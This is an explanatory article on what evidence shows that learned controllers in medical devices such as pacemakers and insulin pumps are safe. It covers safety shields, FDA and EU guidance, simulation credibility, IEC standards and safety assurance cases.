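The switch is still useful when retraining doesn't remove every mistake. In another experiment, a small rover had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable choice from 100 in 1,000 to eight, and the switch would have caught those eight.

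A controller trained behind a shield may not learn which actions to avoid. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum and always replaced bad actions with safe ones. When tested without the shield, these controllers made an unrecoverable choice in all 1,000 runs. Controllers that received a penalty for each bad action made no such choices. Komp similarly warns that rewarding an agent for an action that the shield has corrected teaches it to repeat the mistake.

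### What the guard has to get right

With a guard in place, the safety argument depends on the backup controller, the switching rule and the model that predicts the next state, rather than on a network with thousands of weights. These are easier to verify, and engineers can keep the proof when they retrain the network. But the proof is only as good as the model and the rules behind it. If the pacemaker rules omit the refractory restart, a shield built from them would make the controller omit it too.

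The insulin guarantee also covers only low glucose. Turning off the pump can't bring down high glucose, and a person with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for long. The guarantee also depends on a linear model of the patient, which Phan and colleagues simulate to decide whether a state is recoverable. If the patient goes for a run after the pump stops, glucose may fall further than the model predicts, and the switch may have accepted an unrecoverable state. They leave such differences between model and patient to future work.

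Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring a safety margin and comparing each prediction with the next glucose reading. If the two differ by more than the margin, the backup can take over before the error grows. Engineers can also test the margin on patient records. If 3,000 randomly chosen predictions from different patients all stay within it, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that at most one prediction in 1,000 falls outside. Engineers still have to sample patients to find out how often the model is wrong, even though the proof removes the need to sample the controller's decisions.

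## What evidence do regulators and standards ask for?

No medical device rule in the United States or the European Union sets a number of error-free steps or hours for a learned controller. Neither does the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its guidance on automatic therapy devices or on simulation, nor do the main international standards for medical software. Regulators want several kinds of evidence, and more of it when an error could do more harm. IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial equipment, links failure-free hours to levels of safety, but it doesn't apply to most medical devices.

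FDA sets numerical limits where manufacturers can measure an error directly. For glucose sensors that feed automated insulin pumps, it requires 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of the true blood value. Manufacturers can check this by taking blood samples, but no blood sample can show the correct dose of insulin.

### What FDA recommends for closed-loop devices

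The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the patient, such as blood pressure, and adjust the treatment automatically. Insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines can work this way. The guidance applies only partly to pacemakers, because implants raise further questions, such as the effects of long-term use.

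Guidance is not binding, but US law requires manufacturers to verify and validate their designs. Verification shows that a device meets its specification, and validation shows that a device built to that specification does what patients and users need. Finding zero errors against a specification is therefore evidence for verification only.

| Evidence | What FDA recommends | In the 2024 pacemaker test |
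|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Vary the patients, disturbances and device faults, and show that the patient model is credible | Six disease states, no sensing faults |
| Bench | Connect the real device to a simulated patient in real time, and account for delays in the test equipment | Not included |
| Animals | Study what analysis, bench tests and clinical studies can't, and justify the choice of animal | Not included |
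| People | No fixed study design; manufacturers should discuss their plans with FDA | Not included |

FDA also recommends stress tests on the finished device under the worst conditions that doctors could realistically expect. These conditions include noisy or missing sensor signals and failures in the part that delivers the treatment. For a pacemaker, examples would be muscle noise that looks like a heartbeat and a pacing pulse that fails to make the heart contract.

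Manufacturers can also show that the device meets its specification for every combination of adjustable settings. A pacemaker with five settings of ten values each would have 100,000 combinations. Running each for 50,000 steps would take 5 billion steps, or about 83 minutes at a million steps a second. The published pacemaker results appear to come from a single lower rate of 60 beats per minute, so testing every combination would add more evidence than a longer run at the same settings.

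FDA recommends validating a device under the conditions it will meet throughout its expected use in a patient, which is the closest it comes to requiring a duration. The manufacturer of a pacemaker meant to be used for 20 years would have to consider how the patient's disease might progress in that time, but FDA doesn't ask for a 20-year test. Several short simulations of a heart at different ages could provide better evidence than simulating 20 years of a heart that doesn't change.

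FDA expects that engineers will generally use one patient model to design a controller and a different, often more detailed one to evaluate it. Komp and colleagues used the same kind of simulated heart for both. Evaluating the controller on a second heart model with backward conduction would have been closer to what FDA describes.

For learned controllers, FDA wants manufacturers to describe the model, how its developers trained it, and how they divided the data between training and testing. Manufacturers should also explain why those data represent the intended patients. FDA deliberately left detailed recommendations on machine learning out of the guidance, and it advises manufacturers to discuss their test plans with the agency.

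### How credible must the simulated patient be?

A simulated test is persuasive only if the simulated patient is credible. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) explains how to judge the credibility of models built from physical or biological principles. Its method extends V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The guidance doesn't cover models that consist only of machine learning, so in a pacemaker test it would apply to the simulated heart but not to the neural network. Even the simulated heart may not qualify if it only schedules beats without modelling how signals travel.

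Pras Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, went through the method's nine steps in FDA's webinar of the same title (2024). The manufacturer first states a specific question about the real world. For the pacemaker, this might be whether the controller delivers every required ventricular pace to patients with complete AV block at a given set of timer settings, whereas "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then describes exactly how the simulation will help answer its question, and what other evidence there will be.

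The third step is to assess the model risk, which is the chance that relying on the simulation leads to a wrong decision and harms someone. It has two parts:

- Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do, taking into account both how severe the harm is and how likely.

The same 350,000 steps can therefore be enough for one decision and far too few for another. The ratings below come from applying the method to the pacemaker test, not from FDA.

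| Decision | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue developing the training method | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Try the controller briefly in a clinic, with a conventional pacemaker ready to take over | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Implant the controller with no backup and no further tests | High | High | High |

Komp and colleagues used their test for a decision like the one in the first row, where a wrong answer would mostly have wasted research time.

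Higher model risk calls for better evidence that the simulation matches reality. FDA recommends grading each kind of evidence by how rigorous it is. For bench experiments that check a model, the grades could be one test sample, several, or a statistically meaningful number. For a simulated heart, they might range from one patient's recordings to those of a large, representative group. The decision in the last row would need the large group.

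That scale does not include the number of error-free steps. Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, distinguish between validating a controller and validating the patient model used to test it. The 350,000 steps are evidence about the controller, and would have been the same even if the simulated heart had poorly matched a real one.

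FDA doesn't state how much credibility each type of application needs. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) describes the framework as "not prescriptive". A fixed number of steps would be a poor standard because it would cover years for a glucose controller but hours for a pacemaker, and a manufacturer could reach it by shortening the time step or simulating easier patients. However, nobody can tell from the guidance whether a particular test will be enough. FDA addresses this by reviewing the plan before the manufacturer carries it out.

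Researchers have often skipped this kind of check. Parvinian and colleagues at the FDA reviewed the patient models used to test automatic controllers for intensive care. Several groups had altered an existing model of how blood pressure responds to the drug sodium nitroprusside, so that they could test controllers on patients who were more or less sensitive to it. They rarely provided evidence that the altered model still behaved like a human body. A controller may therefore pass such a test by handling simulated patients who could not exist, without being tested on some kinds of real patients.

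### What did the diabetes simulator replace?

In 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin controllers. Researchers no longer needed animal results before testing a new controller in people. They could instead test it on hundreds of virtual patients, including children, and use those results to support an application for a human trial.

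The simulator did not replace the human trial. A pump can also fail because its tube gets blocked or its user misunderstands an alarm. FDA warns in its closed-loop guidance that people's mistakes with automatic devices are not always predictable until they use the device in realistic conditions. For example, someone who trusts the pump too much may stop checking it, and the virtual patients do not simulate that behavior.

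FDA accepted the diabetes simulator for only one purpose, and that acceptance doesn't extend to other simulators, such as one of the heart. Rewriting the same diabetes model in another programming language could introduce mistakes, so FDA's method for assessing a model's credibility includes checking that the software implements the equations correctly.

In its closed-loop guidance, FDA describes simulation as a possible alternative or supplement to animal studies, clinical studies or both. If a manufacturer used simulation instead of a clinical study, the model influence would be very high, and the manufacturer would need correspondingly strong evidence that the simulation matched patients.

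### What happens when the weights change?

Retraining a controller resets its count of error-free steps, but some of the other evidence remains valid. The manufacturer can still use its validation of the simulated heart, provided the new controller doesn't put the heart in conditions that the validation didn't cover. Tests of the battery and leads also remain valid if the hardware is the same and the new controller doesn't pace much more often.

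Manufacturers normally have to ask FDA to review a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets them agree on certain changes with FDA in advance. Once the plan is authorised, they don't need a new application for each change it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and issued a further final version in August 2025.

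A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a learned pacemaker, the first part might permit retraining to adjust the AV interval within fixed limits. The second might require an error-free simulated run of a stated length, a repeat of any formal proof and a comparison with patient recordings. The plan doesn't authorise an update that fails a required test or goes beyond the permitted changes.

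The test in a plan needs to be stricter than a single 95% test because the manufacturer may use it many times, and each use is another chance for a poor update to pass by luck. Engineers could use a higher confidence level for each update.

A device that keeps learning inside the patient is harder to fit into this system, because testing every new set of weights for 30 simulated years would be impractical on an implant. The plan could instead rely on a fixed shield whose proof holds for any weights, like the insulin switch that Phan and colleagues designed.

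FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers how to develop, test and monitor AI devices throughout their lives. It appeared in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and manufacturers were still waiting for the final version in October 2026. FDA had placed the final version on the second-tier list of an earlier agenda, but it is now a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

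### Two ways to treat software failure

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A manufacturer that can't estimate the probability lists the possible consequences and uses them to decide what protection the device needs. The FDA recommends this standard in its closed-loop guidance.

IEC 62304 is the standard for developing medical software. Under its 2015 amendment, manufacturers who classify a program must assume that its probability of failure is 1. They then consider what could happen to the patient after allowing for any protection outside that software.

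| Class | Worst remaining outcome if the software fails |
|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk |
| B | Unacceptable risk of a non-serious injury |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

The class determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must design, document and test the program. A learned pacemaker controller with no backup would be in class C even after 30 error-free years in simulation. An independent conventional pacemaker that took over after a missed pace could put the controller in a lower class, because the patient would be much less likely to be harmed.

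The standard assumes failure because experts have not agreed on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. Software fails whenever it meets a situation it handles wrongly, rather than by wearing out like a mechanical part. Assuming failure directs engineers' attention to safeguards, but it also means that a long test doesn't count toward the classification, even if it is far better than a short one.

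IEC 61508, by contrast, centers on failure rates. Industrial protection systems often have one clear job, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers need a failure rate for that job so they can combine it with the rates of other equipment and work out how often an accident would happen. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted rates for dangerous failures.

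The table gives these ranges for systems that operate continuously. The last column applies the rule of three to both ends of each range.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 to 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million to 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million to 300 million |
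| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million to 3 billion |

For systems that act only in an emergency, the levels depend on the chance of failure each time the system is called on, known as a demand. SIL 4 requires a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 to 300,000 failure-free demands to show at 95% confidence. Showing it at 99% confidence takes about 50% more demands.

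An annex to IEC 61508 describes this kind of calculation for existing software and sets conditions for using it. The test inputs must occur as often as they would in real use, the tests must be independent with respect to the causes of failure, and the engineers must be able to detect every failure. The annex is advisory. For new software, the standard relies mainly on development methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels.

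The pacemaker run of 2.75 hours is about 100,000 times too short for even the easiest SIL 1 target. A fast simulator could supply the missing hours overnight, but the longer run still wouldn't meet the first condition, because a simulated heart doesn't produce every rhythm as often as patients' hearts do. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, the main series of safety standards for electrical medical devices. A manufacturer can still use the calculation, but meeting a SIL target wouldn't by itself satisfy a medical regulator.

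Engineers can combine the two approaches. When deciding whether to add a backup, they could assume that the controller will fail. They could then use failure-free hours to estimate how often the backup will have to act.

### The European rules

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts implanted pacemakers in class III, its highest risk class, along with closed-loop devices that diagnose the patient's condition and largely determine the treatment. An independent body must assess the evidence before the manufacturer can sell such a device. The regulation requires software to be reliable and to perform as intended, and manufacturers must develop and test it according to the state of the art. They generally need a clinical investigation for implants and class III devices, with exceptions such as some modifications of a device they already sell.

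The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and the manufacturer must state its accuracy in the instructions. Like FDA, the EU allows planned changes. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

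### Where a test fits in a safety argument

There is no official number of error-free steps to meet, so a manufacturer has to explain why its evidence is enough. It can do this in a safety assurance case, which breaks a broad claim, such as "this controller is safe", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. FDA has suggested that manufacturers of infusion pumps submit one.

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues built a partial safety case for a learned insulin controller in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). They divided the controller into a neural network that predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes and an algorithm that uses the prediction to choose a dose. The case therefore needs two main claims: that the predictions are good enough, and that the dosing is safe if they are. They developed only the first, and also left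 for later the claim that the network would work safely as part of the whole device.

The network was trained on 40 simulated days from each of 20 virtual patients, with a fifth of the data set aside for testing. Its typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the study's limit of 12 mg/dL.

They then used formal verification to check whether the network had learned basic facts about the body. For example, its predictions should not jump by more than 40 mg/dL in five minutes, and a large meal should raise glucose. The network broke every rule they checked, despite its excellent test score. Some violations may have involved combinations of glucose, insulin and meals that no patient would have, because the verifier considered the full range of each. The result still shows that a small average error doesn't imply sensible predictions for every input.

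Bagheri and colleagues narrowed the ranges and adjusted the limits by trial and error. The network then satisfied five of the eight rules. A larger network satisfied seven but broke one that the smaller network had satisfied, so a proof about one network can't be carried over to another. One of the checks on the larger network took 16 days. If the manufacturer has to repeat a check that long after every retraining, frequent updates become difficult.

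The assurance case also required evidence about the data, which revealed a weakness in the test score. Glucose was normal in 99.75% of the samples and low in only 0.11%, so the test set probably contained fewer than 100 low readings. The network could have predicted all of them badly with little effect on its average error. Bagheri and colleagues had also removed ten of the original 30 virtual patients because their simulated glucose fell below zero. Negative glucose is impossible, but those patients may have been the most prone to dangerous lows.

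An assurance case for the learned pacemaker would need at least five claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The pacing rules are right for these patients | Review by heart-rhythm specialists |
| The device senses heartbeats correctly | Bench tests and patient recordings |
| The simulated heart behaves like a real one | Comparison with patient recordings |
| The frozen controller follows the rules | Error-free run, formal verification |
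| The finished device carries out each decision on time | Tests on the real hardware |

The 350,000 error-free steps are evidence for the claim in the fourth row. More error-free steps would strengthen that evidence, but a patient could still be harmed if any of the other four claims were false.
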